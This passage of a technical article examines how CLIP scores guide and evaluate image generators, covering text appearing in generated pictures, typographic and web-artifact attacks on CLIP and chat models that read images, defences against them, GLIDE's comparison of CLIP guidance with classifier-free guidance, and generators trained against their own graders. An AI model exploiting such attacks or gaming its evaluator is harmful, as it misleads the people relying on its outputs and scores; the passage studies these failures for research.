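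The pictures sometimes contained letters that were not in the prompt. The Japanese word for bicycle produced a picture that looked like a Google Maps screenshot, with a Japanese-looking character in one corner. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race, which may reflect another meaning of "fast".

Curves are well suited to writing. In capitals, "YETI" takes about ten strokes, or 4 percent of the 256 curves in a standard drawing. The program can move each curve independently, so it can form a letter in an empty corner without disturbing the rest of the picture. If a few strokes roughly resembling a "Y" raise the similarity a little, the gradient can improve them step by step.

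Writing words into the picture is much harder with a GAN. BigGAN learned from photographs in which writing was incidental, and none of its inputs places a particular word in a particular corner. To write "Yeti", the search would have to find a combination of inputs that produces four legible letters, and most changes along the way would alter the whole scene. Frans and colleagues conclude that neither BigGAN nor VQGAN can write text.

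### Letters in VQGAN+CLIP's pictures

For VQGAN, that conclusion is too strong. Materzyńska and colleagues used VQGAN+CLIP to generate 1,000 pictures from single English words and 1,000 from meaningless strings, and the pictures often spelled out the prompt. Those for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" show both what the word refers to and letters from the word. Meaningless strings produced text more often than real words did, probably because CLIP associates no object with them.

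VQGAN's grid may explain the difference from BigGAN, because it lets the search build up letters in one place, much as CLIPDraw does with its curves. The prompts may also matter. Frans and colleagues compared the generators on seven phrases, most of which describe something easy to depict, while many of the single words, such as "economics" or "formal", are harder to depict.

Materzyńska and colleagues used a text-recognition program to count the pictures that contained text. A picture counted if the detected word covered more than 10 percent of it and shared at least two letters with the prompt. They compared ordinary CLIP with two altered versions, each of which multiplies CLIP's embeddings by a matrix. One matrix was trained to preserve spelling information ("learn to spell") and the other to remove it ("forget to spell").

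Pictures guided by "learn to spell" contained text 25.43 percent more often than those guided by ordinary CLIP, and 54.92 percent more often than those guided by "forget to spell". If these are percentage points, the difference between ordinary CLIP and "forget to spell" was about 29 points, so at least 29 percent of the ordinary CLIP pictures contained text. The prompts were single words, half of them meaningless, and ordinary descriptions of scenes may have produced text less often. Matching two letters is also a lenient criterion for text.

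The experiment is also good evidence that CLIP's response to letters caused most of the text. The generator and the prompts stayed the same and only the score changed, yet removing information about spelling from the score removed most of the text. The "forget to spell" pictures still contained some marks that looked like writing, but they resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet.

Users of VQGAN+CLIP saw the same thing. Unlimited Dream Co.'s *Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part two*, a guide to using artists' names in prompts, warns that unwanted writing or faces from an artist's work can appear in the picture and get worse the longer the program runs. In AI Weirdness' *Generating images from an internet grab bag*, Janelle Shane tried to generate a chrome toaster and got a shiny metal object whose edges reflected the colours and patterns of the Google Chrome logo. Shane doubted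 that the program could make a chrome toaster without the logo. Evidently, a logo can enter a picture in the same way as a word if CLIP associates it with part of the prompt.

There is less evidence of this for CLIP-guided diffusion. In the discussion *Images without 'words'*, one user recommends a negative weight on "Graffiti" to remove text "on disco", presumably Disco Diffusion, a popular program that steers a diffusion model with CLIP. The user was answering a question about misspelled words in pictures from Stable Diffusion, which normally uses classifier-free guidance rather than the gradient of a CLIP score. Generators can also learn to produce lettering from their training pictures, so text in a picture isn't proof that a CLIP score caused it.

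### Negative prompts against text

Frans and colleagues tried to suppress the writing in "Hashtag" with a negative prompt, a text that the drawing should not match. They used "Words and text". CLIPDraw then tries to raise the similarity with the prompt T while lowering the similarity with the negative prompt N, which counts 0.3 times as much. Each altered copy of the drawing contributes

cos(I, T) − 0.3 · cos(I, N)

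to the total that the program maximizes. Starting from the same random curves, the drawing with the negative prompt contained fewer words, but it still contained some.

Some words can remain because adding a word improves the objective whenever it raises the first similarity by more than 0.3 times what it adds to the second. A word that brings the drawing 0.05 closer to the prompt will remain unless it also brings it about 0.17 closer to "Words and text". For a prompt like "Hashtag", where the word itself matches so well, the penalty is unlikely to outweigh the gain. A larger weight would remove more words, but it would also push the drawing away from everything else that CLIP associates with text, such as signs and book covers.

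Negative prompts could also strongly affect features other than text. When Frans and colleagues penalized "Purple" and "Red" in a drawing of a torii gate, the traditional entrance to a Japanese shrine, the gate turned mostly green. But many other negative prompts had almost no effect, and they found none that reliably improved quality. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often negative prompts work against text.

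Unlimited Dream Co. also had mixed results with negative weights. It gave "face" a weight of −1 to keep the face of the designer William Morris out of a floral pattern, but the result had shapes that were half head and half flower, with blank areas where the faces would have been. The guide's best advice is to stop the run before the unwanted feature appears.

### When lettering counts as a failure

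Lettering is sometimes correct. Someone who asks for a stop sign wants to see the word "STOP", and a picture of a Snickers is less accurate without the name on the wrapper. "Hashtag" is a borderline case, because a hashtag is a piece of writing but normally consists of the # sign and a keyword, not the word "hashtag".

If CLIPDraw draws a recognizable yeti taking a selfie and writes "Yeti" in the corner, the picture isn't adversarial, because a person would still say that it shows what the prompt describes. The letters are unnecessary, though, and may have raised the score unfairly. A canvas with only the words "a raccoon driving a tractor" is adversarial because it scores high without showing a raccoon or a tractor.

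Fort argues, with good reason, that a sticker with a category name on it shouldn't count as a traditional adversarial attack. Unlike a pixel pattern, the word is visible and people understand it, and captions often include words written in the picture. A poster that says "Third Eye" may well have "Third Eye" as its caption, so a high score for the poster is correct by the standard of CLIP's training.

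A person using a text-to-image system usually wants a picture of the thing described, but the CLIP score measures only whether the picture might have the prompt as its caption. A useful check is to cover the lettering, see whether the rest of the picture still shows what the prompt describes, and measure how far the CLIP similarity falls. The *Vogue* monster would pass and the written-out raccoon prompt would fail, although paint.wtf's penalty could apply to both.

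### What remains of the apple

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E, provided another way to examine the labelled apple. Its decoder is a diffusion model that produces pictures from a CLIP image embedding. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) gave the decoder the embeddings of three photographs of a Granny Smith apple and compared the resulting pictures with CLIP's choice among three labels.

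| Photograph | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple without a label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

CLIP assigned a probability of nearly 1 to the label "iPod" for the second photograph. The decoder still generated apples from the photograph's embedding with high probability, and it never generated an iPod. The embedding must therefore have retained the information that the picture contained an apple.

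The percentages make the error look larger than it is. A probability of 99.98 percent against 0.02 percent means odds of about 5,000 to 1. If the model's scale factor is at the usual cap of 100, that corresponds to a lead of only 0.085 in cosine similarity. The note moved the embedding enough for "iPod" to score highest, but the embedding still reflected the apple. None of the three labels accurately described the photograph, which showed an apple with a note on it.

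Results from the "forget to spell" matrix support this. Materzyńska and colleagues tested it on 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels. Ordinary CLIP identified the object in 49.4 percent of them, and CLIP with the matrix applied did so in 77.2 percent. Multiplying an embedding by a matrix can't add information about the object, so that information must already have been in the original embedding. The matrix also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7 to 50.4 percent.

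### Newer models and defences

Later CLIP-type models still respond to writing in images, but to very different degrees. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. They tested whether each photograph's similarity score was higher for the object's name or for the written word, then covered the writing with the colour of the note and repeated the test. Across 99 models, the writing reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

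| Model | Training data | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Random guessing between the two answers would score 50 percent. OpenAI's original models in the table score below that, so they match the image to the written word more often than to the object. The much larger ViT-bigG does slightly worse than the small ViT-B/32 trained on LAION data, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

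The training data makes a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one architecture, ViT-B/16, trained on different collections. With the writing visible, a copy trained on unfiltered web images got 88.7 percent right, while a copy trained on the part of that collection that CLIP had scored highly got 71.2 percent. This may be because CLIP gives high scores to pictures with their captions written in them, so filtering with CLIP keeps more of these pictures and trains the new model to rely on writing. The filtered data may also have produced a generally better model that can read more, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

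Westerhoff and colleagues also tested chat models that accept images. Several versions of LLaVA, an open chat model, use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scores 33.9 percent on the test by itself. LLaVA scored about 58 percent with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9 percent with one of 34 billion. The larger language model could evidently recover the object from the encoder's output, as DALL-E 2's decoder had from the embedding. However, LLaVA receives more detailed output than the single embedding used for a CLIP score. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 96.8 percent.

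Other researchers have tried to repair CLIP itself. Its newer image encoders divide a picture into patches and use units called attention heads to collect information from them. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) trained small classifiers on the encoder's layers to locate where it processes writing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for heads that respond to groups of pictures with little in common except their lettering. They then reduced the attention these heads give to the patches. In tests with five versions of CLIP and four sets of attacks, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1 percent. Another version does this only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures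 without text, which reduces the loss further.

A defence against misleading words may not stop other text and graphics that have the same effect. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues searched for text that doesn't name the target category and for graphics such as logos. Some combinations succeeded in every case, and the attacks worked on other models with up to 90 percent effectiveness. Curating the training data had minimal effect on the success rate, in contrast to the large differences in the SCAM tests. Both results can be right, because Westerhoff and colleagues used fixed words not chosen for a particular model, whereas a search can find whatever text or symbol a model still associates with the target.

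## CLIP-guided diffusion and the human test in GLIDE

Some of the artists who were steering VQGAN with CLIP's gradient also tried it on diffusion models at the time. In December 2021, Nichol and colleagues compared this method with a newer one that doesn't use CLIP. They tested both in GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion system, first with automatic scores and then with human votes. CLIP guidance got higher CLIP scores, but people preferred the pictures made without it.

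### From noise to a picture

Diffusion involves what Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024), in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, call a forward and a backward process. The forward process takes a real picture and adds a little random noise at each of many steps, until only noise is left. The backward process, which the network has to learn, starts from noise and removes it step by step.

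Write x₀ for the clean picture and xₜ for its state after t steps. All the forward steps up to t have the same combined effect as a single larger one:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. When aₜ is 0.5, the picture and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71.

In training, the network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict the added noise ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network's output gives a mean μ and a variance Σ for a slightly cleaner picture, and the program draws that picture at random from the corresponding bell curve. Nichol and colleagues used 250 steps in their tests.

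The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the finished picture at any point along the way:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. In the early steps this estimate is blurry, because many different pictures could lie behind the same noise and the network predicts something like their average.

GLIDE's main network has 3.5 billion parameters and generates images at 64 × 64 pixels. A second diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters, which also receives the caption, enlarges them to 256 × 256.

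### Guidance with and without CLIP

Guidance strengthens the caption's influence on each step. CLIP guidance adapts classifier guidance, an earlier technique that uses the gradient of an image classifier to push the picture towards a chosen category. A classifier knows only a fixed list of categories, so Nichol and colleagues put CLIP in its place. If c is the caption, the mean of each step becomes

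μ̂(xₜ | c) = μ(xₜ | c) + s · Σ(xₜ | c) · ∇ₓₜ [ f(xₜ) · g(c) ]

The term in brackets is the product of CLIP's image and text embeddings. The user sets the guidance scale s, which determines how far the mean moves along the gradient of this product, with no guidance at s = 0. This scale is separate from the scale factor that CLIP learns in training.

In a blog post titled *Guidance*, Dieleman (2022) explains classifier guidance as a change in which pictures are likely. Applied to CLIP, the argument says that the program draws pictures approximately from

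p(x | c) · exp( s · f(x) · g(c) )

instead of from the model's own distribution p(x | c). If one picture's embedding product is higher than another's by Δ, guidance multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(sΔ). With reranking, the number of candidates limits how much likelier a picture can become, but here the user can raise the factor by raising s. The first term still counts, though. A picture that the diffusion model considers nearly impossible stays unlikely at a moderate s, whereas VQGAN+CLIP has no term that measures how plausible the whole picture is.

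The rival method is classifier-free guidance. During a final round of training, Nichol and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the captions with an empty text, so that GLIDE learned to predict the noise with or without a caption. At each step of generation, the program asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂(xₜ | c) = ε(xₜ | ∅) + s · [ ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ | ∅) ]

where ∅ is the empty text. Suppose that for one colour value the network predicts 0.10 without the caption and 0.14 with it. At s = 3 the program uses 0.10 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.22. At s = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction for the caption, so "no guidance" means s = 1 here but s = 0 for CLIP guidance, and the two scales can't be compared directly.

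### Why a classifier's gradient is a risky guide

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022, first presented in a shorter version in 2021), Ho and Salimans observed that classifier guidance resembles a gradient-based attack on an image classifier. They asked whether it improved FID and the Inception Score, which are also computed with a classifier, only because it was adversarial against such models. Their own formula contains no classifier gradient, so its steps aren't an attack of this kind. They still obtained a similar trade-off between the two scores, which suggests that the earlier gains didn't depend on fooling the classifier.

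Dieleman gives a reason to expect the two methods to differ. A classifier can ignore most of what is in a picture when naming its category, so its gradient may point in arbitrary or even adversarial directions. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so the difference between its two predictions is a more dependable guide.

A mathematical result supports the first half of this argument. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its training loss and accuracy stay the same, so training doesn't ensure that the gradients make sense. The same should be true of CLIP, because its contrastive loss has the same form as a classifier's, with captions in place of categories. When the researchers guided image generation with a classifier trained to resist attacks, the pictures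 had less adversarial noise and fitted the target category better.

### Crowson's notebooks

Katherine Crowson, who had published the VQGAN+CLIP notebook, released notebooks for CLIP-guided diffusion in 2021. EleutherAI's *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, a short project entry, describes the method as a cheap way to make pictures from text with existing models. According to nerdyrodent's *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*, a version for home computers, the original 256-pixel notebook used a diffusion model that OpenAI had trained on ImageNet without category labels. A 512-pixel notebook used a similar model adapted from one trained with labels.

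These diffusion models took no captions as input, so the prompt could affect the image only through CLIP's gradient. GLIDE's diffusion model already takes the caption as input, and guidance only strengthens the caption's effect.

The public CLIP models were trained on finished pictures from the web, but a diffusion model's picture is covered in noise for most of the process. An encoder not trained on such noisy pictures may produce a meaningless embedding for them, and so a meaningless gradient. Replacing the noisy picture with the estimate x̂₀ removes the noise, but in the early steps this estimate is blurry, which also makes it unlike most of CLIP's training pictures.

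The notebooks worked around this with several additions. Weights & Biases' *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a report on two test runs, describes how the program blends the noisy picture with the clean estimate and passes random cutouts of the blend to CLIP. The share of the noisy picture grows over the run, as the noise in it fades. The program then combines several losses. In a packaged version, afiaka87, in *clip-guided-diffusion*, lists three with their default weights:

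| Loss | What it does | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP spherical distance | Moves the cutouts' embeddings towards the prompt's | 1,000 |
| Smoothing | Reduces noise in the second half of the run | 50 |
| Colour range | Keeps colour values from leaving the valid range | 50 |

The weights multiply quantities of different sizes, so they don't measure how much each loss matters. But two of the three losses exist to control side effects. According to the package's description, Replicate's *clip guided diffusion*, generation can be "somewhat unstable" and some captions need different weights. The description also says that the pictures are heavily biased towards what is in ImageNet, so concrete captions work better than abstract ones.

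The gradient could still push a diffusion model to make images it would not make on its own. For their public release, Nichol and colleagues trained a small version of GLIDE on data without pictures of people. In their tests, this model never produced a recognizable human by itself. When they used it in Crowson's program with a public CLIP model, the combination had some ability to make face-like objects for the prompt "a happy person". Reranking would have had almost no such images to select from.

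### A CLIP trained on noisy pictures

To address this, OpenAI trained new CLIP models on noisy pictures. The image encoder of a noised CLIP, f(xₜ, t), takes both a picture xₜ from the forward process and its step number t. It learns to match pictures and captions with the same contrastive loss as the original CLIP. The guidance formula above then works unchanged, without cutouts or extra losses.

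For the main experiment, Nichol and colleagues trained a large noised CLIP model (ViT-L) on 64 × 64 pixel images. Half of its training data came from the original CLIP's dataset and half from DALL-E's. They trained it for 390,000 steps with batches of about 32,000 image-text pairs, then for another 30,000 steps on a broader set of web images.

GLIDE also compares guidance by a noised CLIP with Crowson's program. The researchers replaced the public CLIP with a smaller noised one, trained on the same data as the original. They used it to guide an ImageNet diffusion model at 64 × 64 pixels, and then enlarged the results. The diffusion model also needed a category label, so they gave it a different random one at every step. They judged the pictures to be as good as those from Crowson's program or better, though their method was much simpler.

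The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on noise, because the two programs used different diffusion models at different resolutions and only one enlarged its pictures afterwards. Later theory does favour OpenAI's explanation. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance with a network trained only on clean pictures is more sensitive to adversarial gradients.

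Random noise covers faint patterns that depend on exact pixel values, so in the early steps a noised CLIP can respond only to large shapes and colours. In this respect the noise works like FuseDream's random alterations. Fine patterns could still enter in the last steps, when little noise is left, but the variance Σ in the guidance formula is also small then, so the guidance changes the image less.

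### The scores and the votes

Nichol and colleagues first compared the two kinds of guidance using automatic scores. They generated 30,000 pictures for MS-COCO captions at 64 × 64 pixels, varied each method's guidance scale and plotted pairs of scores against each other. They used FID, the Inception Score, the CLIP score, precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that the generator can match.

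Raising the guidance scale improves some scores and worsens others, so each method produces a trade-off curve, and the better method's curve lies further out. Classifier-free guidance was best or nearly best throughout on the trade-offs between FID and Inception Score and between precision and recall. CLIP guidance did better on the trade-off between CLIP score and FID, where it could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance could.

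Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance had achieved the last result by "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than by making pictures that fit their captions better. To test this, they showed people pairs of 256 × 256 pixel pictures and had them vote on caption match or photorealism, as in the comparisons with DALL-E.

The team first ran separate votes to find the guidance scale people liked best for each method, which was 3.0 for classifier-free guidance and 2.0 for CLIP guidance. They then compared the two methods at these scales with GLIDE without guidance, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question. They therefore tested CLIP guidance at the scale people preferred, not at an extreme one that might have produced obvious nonsense.

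Nichol and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, a system best known from chess:

| Method | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

### From Elo scores to odds

Only the difference between two Elo scores has a meaning. If method A has the score E(A) and method B has E(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

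P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E(A) − E(B)) / 400))

The fitting procedure chooses the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible under this formula. On caption match, classifier-free guidance leads CLIP guidance by 110.9 − 29.3 = 81.6 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.204, and 10 to the power of 0.204 is 1.60, so classifier-free guidance wins 1.60 times for every loss, or about 62 percent of the time. The other pairs work the same way:

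| Comparison | Wins on caption match | Wins on photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 62% | 71% |
| CLIP guidance against no guidance | 69% | 52% |
| Classifier-free guidance against no guidance | 78% | 73% |

These percentages are estimated from the fitted scores rather than counted directly, and ties pull them towards 50 percent. The main result, 62 percent, is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the 1,000 votes were divided among the three pairs, the standard error for one pair would be at most 2.7 points, and 62 percent is 12 points from an even split, more than four times the standard error. The 52 percent for CLIP guidance on photorealism, however, could easily be due to chance.

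People ranked the two methods in the opposite order from the CLIP score. But they also preferred CLIP guidance to no guidance by 69 percent to 31 on caption match, so part of the improvement in CLIP score reflected a better caption match. On this question, CLIP guidance gained 135.5 Elo points over no guidance, or 62 percent of the 217.1 points that classifier-free guidance gained. On photorealism, it gained only 15.4 points, or 9 percent of classifier-free guidance's 171.3. DALL-E's reranking similarly produced a clear gain in caption match but no consistent gain in realism.

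### How far the votes support the diagnosis

The votes show that the CLIP score was a poor guide for choosing between these two methods. They are weaker evidence of how many pictures were adversarial, because a CLIP-guided picture can lose the vote and still match its caption, just less well than its rival. To count adversarial images, Nichol and colleagues would have had to check whether each picture showed the described scene at all.

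Realism may also have influenced the votes on caption match. Classifier-free pictures looked much more like photographs, and someone comparing two pictures of a dog on a sofa may decide that the more convincing dog fits the caption better. Part of the 62 percent could come from this, which would make the true difference in caption match smaller than the difference in votes. The reversal could also arise partly because CLIP scores classifier-free pictures too low, in addition to scoring CLIP-guided pictures too high.

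FID and the Inception Score, which don't depend on CLIP, also favoured classifier-free guidance, so they give some independent support to the human evaluators' preference. But neither metric uses the caption, so they can confirm only the difference in general image quality.

Nichol and colleagues guided the diffusion with a noised ViT-L CLIP model and scored the pictures with a different one, the public ViT-B/16. By the usual definition, ViT-B/16 was a held-out evaluator, because it wasn't used to make the pictures. Its scores were inflated anyway, so the error must have carried over from one model to the other.

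This is less surprising given what the models have in common. They were trained with the same loss, and half of the noised model's main training data came from the original CLIP's dataset. They also divide images into similar grids, with 16 × 16 patches in the noised model and 14 × 14 in ViT-B/16, so a pattern the size of a patch in one model is close to the size of a patch in the other.

The transfer hints that the error involved something coarse, such as colours, backgrounds or fragments of objects that both models associate with the caption, because the two models differ in size, resolution and training procedure. By contrast, the nearly blank squares that Gupta and colleagues made by altering single colour values fooled only the model used in the search. The noise in the guiding model's input also suggests a coarse error. Neither argument is conclusive, because some fine patterns do transfer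 between networks.

Also, CLIP scored the pictures at 64 × 64 pixels, but people voted on them at 256 × 256, after the second diffusion model had filled in the details. That model might have smoothed away a faint pattern that had raised the CLIP score, or turned it into a visible flaw that lost votes. A 64 × 64 picture has 12,288 colour values, about a twelfth of the number in CLIP's usual input, so it has less room for hidden patterns.

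The GLIDE paper did not test whether the CLIP-guided pictures scored well because of fine pixel patterns or because of ordinary content that CLIP rates too highly. The team could have cropped, shifted and blurred the finished pictures and scored them again, much as Frans and colleagues did with CLIPDraw's drawings. If the CLIP-guided pictures had then lost their lead, fragile patterns would have been the likely cause; otherwise, visible content would have been more likely. The team could also have scored the 256-pixel pictures, so that the CLIP scores and the human votes covered the same images.

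### Ratings in the opposite order

Four months after GLIDE, the paper on VQGAN+CLIP reported a human test with the opposite result. Crowson and colleagues chose 12 prompts and had people rate how well each picture matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. They told the raters to score a poor picture of the right thing higher than a good picture of the wrong thing. OpenAI had refused them access to the full GLIDE and DALL-E models, so they used minDALL-E and both forms of the small public GLIDE.

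| System | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | 4.6 |
| GLIDE (filtered) with CLIP guidance | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE (filtered) with classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |

The three other systems also had an advantage, because the team picked the best of five pictures for each but used the first picture from VQGAN+CLIP.

The two versions of GLIDE are the closest match to OpenAI's experiment. CLIP guidance was rated higher on ten of the 12 prompts and tied on the other two. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all ten untied prompts only about one time in 500. But six of the prompts account for more than 90 percent of the total difference. If the table lists the prompts in the same order as the paper's pictures, the largest gap, 5.0 against 2.8, was for "a futuristic city in synthwave style", and the ties were for a pencil drawing of a waterfall and for "effervescent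 hope".

This does not clearly refute the GLIDE result. There were only twelve prompts, and developers of one of the competing methods chose them, though without knowing how the models would handle them. The paper doesn't give the number of raters. OpenAI used captions of everyday photographs, whereas these prompts are mostly for paintings, drawings and named artistic styles. Crowson and colleagues note that the filtered GLIDE models often produced photorealistic pictures even when the prompt named a painter. For a prompt like "rice farming by Hokusai", a realistic rice field is a failure, however good it looks. Unwanted texture also does less harm in a painting than in a photograph.

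The public model also differed from the one in OpenAI's experiment. It was less than a tenth the size of the full model, and its training data excluded people and some other subjects. Its small size alone probably doesn't explain the low ratings. Nichol and colleagues had trained another 300-million-parameter model on the full data, and classifier-free guidance raised its Elo score for caption match by 207 points, which means raters would prefer the guided image to the unguided one about 77 percent of the time. The researchers didn't compare classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance at that size, so we don't know which would have scored higher.

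The filtered data may matter more. Classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the diffusion model has learned about a caption. If the model has learned little about what synthwave or a Turner painting looks like, its predictions with and without the caption will differ in the wrong ways, and amplifying the difference won't help. CLIP guidance adds a second model. OpenAI trained the noised CLIP it released on both the filtered GLIDE data and a filtered version of the original CLIP dataset, so it could supply knowledge that the generator lacked. CLIP had less to add to the full GLIDE on everyday scenes.

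Both results can therefore be correct. CLIP guidance may help most when the generator is weak and the prompt specifies a style, and least when a strong generator already follows the caption well. This is an inference from two experiments that differ in many respects. The ratings also don't show that the CLIP score measures fidelity, since Crowson and colleagues compared the pictures by human ratings alone.

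### After GLIDE

Classifier-free guidance soon became the standard. Nichol and colleagues used it for the rest of their pictures, including those that people preferred to DALL-E's. In May 2022, Dieleman called it an essential component of both DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, but noted that it greatly reduces the variety of pictures.

Classifier-free guidance also needs no second model, and a team that already trains a diffusion model on captions can add it by leaving out some captions during training. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) notes that gradient-based methods spend computing time backpropagating through a classifier at every step, often several times per step. The method it proposes keeps the classifier but uses only its output, not its gradient, to choose another category as a contrast and set the strength of the guidance.

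DALL-E 2 still relied on CLIP, but used its image embeddings as input to the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues also edited pictures by changing these embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of a caption for the current picture from that of a caption for the desired one. They then rotated the picture's embedding towards this difference, typically a quarter to a half of the way, and decoded the result. This method calculates the new embedding directly, without a long search over pixels that could exploit CLIP's errors.

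CLIP guidance remained in use mainly among artists and in research on editing. OpenAI's code release, *glide text2im*, included notebooks for both kinds of guidance, as did Crowson's later package on PyPI, *v-diffusion-pytorch*. The Disco Diffusion program built on Crowson's notebooks. *CLIP Guided Stable Diffusion*, a notebook on CoCalc, adds CLIP guidance to Stable Diffusion and lets the user choose among seven CLIP models from LAION and OpenAI.

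Song, Shao and colleagues (2023) cite GLIDE in *CLIPVG* when they warn that a search guided by CLIP can be "impaired by adversarial solutions". Their program edits a picture by converting it into coloured shapes and adjusting these with CLIP's gradient. In the examples they show, it produced fewer visible flaws than Disco Diffusion, which uses a diffusion model to keep its pictures natural. If these examples are typical, a diffusion model gives only partial protection against adversarial images.

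Researchers have also kept looking for ways to avoid the problem of noisy inputs. Training a new CLIP on noised pictures is often impractical, so *Composite Diffusion* (2023) applies the ordinary CLIP to the estimate of the clean picture, much as Crowson's notebooks had done. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this too, but it also lets the gradient change only a set fraction of the pixels at each step and rescales the gradient to match the strength of the diffusion model's prediction.

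The original method is now partly of historical interest. Ontario Tech University's 2026 lesson *Conditional Image Generation with Diffusion Models* covers it between classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance. Media Synthesis Museum's online demonstration *CLIP-Guided Diffusion* runs it live in the spirit of Crowson's notebooks and is presented as "an attempt to keep CLIP-guided diffusion alive".

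## Retrieval scores higher than those of real photographs

Nichol and colleagues needed human votes to confirm that CLIP guidance had inflated their CLIP scores. Benchmark tables can show a sign of such inflation without human votes, because many also list the score of real photographs. MS-COCO's annotators wrote each caption while looking at the photograph, so few generated pictures should fit a caption better than its photograph does. Yet some generators score much higher than the photographs, often when the scoring model also helped to train the generator or make the pictures.

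### How R-precision works

R-precision is a multiple-choice test for pictures. A retrieval model, which computes a similarity s between any image and any text, compares a generated picture with its own caption and with 99 captions picked at random from the same collection. The picture passes if its own caption gets the highest similarity. For n pictures,

R-precision = (number of pictures i with s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ) > s(Iᵢ, T) for all 99 false captions T) / n

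Random guessing would score 1 percent. *Fine-grained Cross-modal Fusion based Refinement for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) describes the general version, which puts R true captions among the 100 and counts how many rank in the top R. In practice R is 1.

Only the order of the similarities counts, so R-precision avoids the confusion over scales that affects CLIP scores. But it is a lenient test. Suppose a share p of all captions in the collection would beat the true one for a certain picture. The picture then passes with probability

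(1 − p)⁹⁹

which is 37 percent if p is 1 percent and 91 percent if p is 0.1 percent. A picture of a brown dog on a red sofa will usually pass even if the caption asked for a red dog on a brown sofa, because few of the 99 random captions mention a dog and a sofa at all.

CLIP guidance can raise this score even though the search doesn't use the false captions. It increases the picture's similarity to the true caption, which moves that caption up the ranking unless the similarity to some false caption rises as much.

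### Generators trained against their own grader

For several years, the usual retrieval model was DAMSM, which came from AttnGAN, a 2018 GAN that generates images from captions. DAMSM compares regions of an image with words of the caption, and it was trained on the real image-caption pairs in the generator's training data. AttnGAN and many of its successors also included DAMSM's score in their training loss, so their generators were optimized against the same model later used to evaluate them.

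Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, pointed out that this makes the metric unfair to other designs. A generator trained without DAMSM will probably score lower even if its pictures are just as accurate, so developers have a reason to train with DAMSM whether or not it improves the pictures. They proposed replacing the metric with CLIP R-precision, which runs the same test with CLIP as the retrieval model. They first trained CLIP further on the bird and flower collections they used. On real photographs, this version of CLIP retrieved captions somewhat more accurately than DAMSM (26.2 versus 22.1 percent for birds and 20.0 versus 18.4 percent for flowers).

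They then scored three GANs with both versions. DM-GAN and ControlGAN had been trained with DAMSM, but DF-GAN had not. The bird captions below come from a test about colours, and the flower captions come from a test about shapes.

| Generator | Birds, DAMSM | Birds, CLIP | Flowers, DAMSM | Flowers, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | 64.6% | 53.5% | 61.2% | 49.1% |
| ControlGAN | 56.4% | 39.5% | 56.1% | 33.2% |
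| DF-GAN | 32.8% | 29.1% | 41.5% | 43.5% |

The two generators trained with DAMSM scored 11 to 23 points lower under CLIP than under DAMSM. DF-GAN scored 4 points lower on birds and 2 points higher on flowers. On flowers, ControlGAN led DF-GAN by about 15 points under DAMSM but trailed it by about 10 under CLIP.

None of these three generators used CLIP, so CLIP was a held-out evaluator for all of them. It was no longer held out once people began using it to generate pictures.

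### FuseDream's results on two graders

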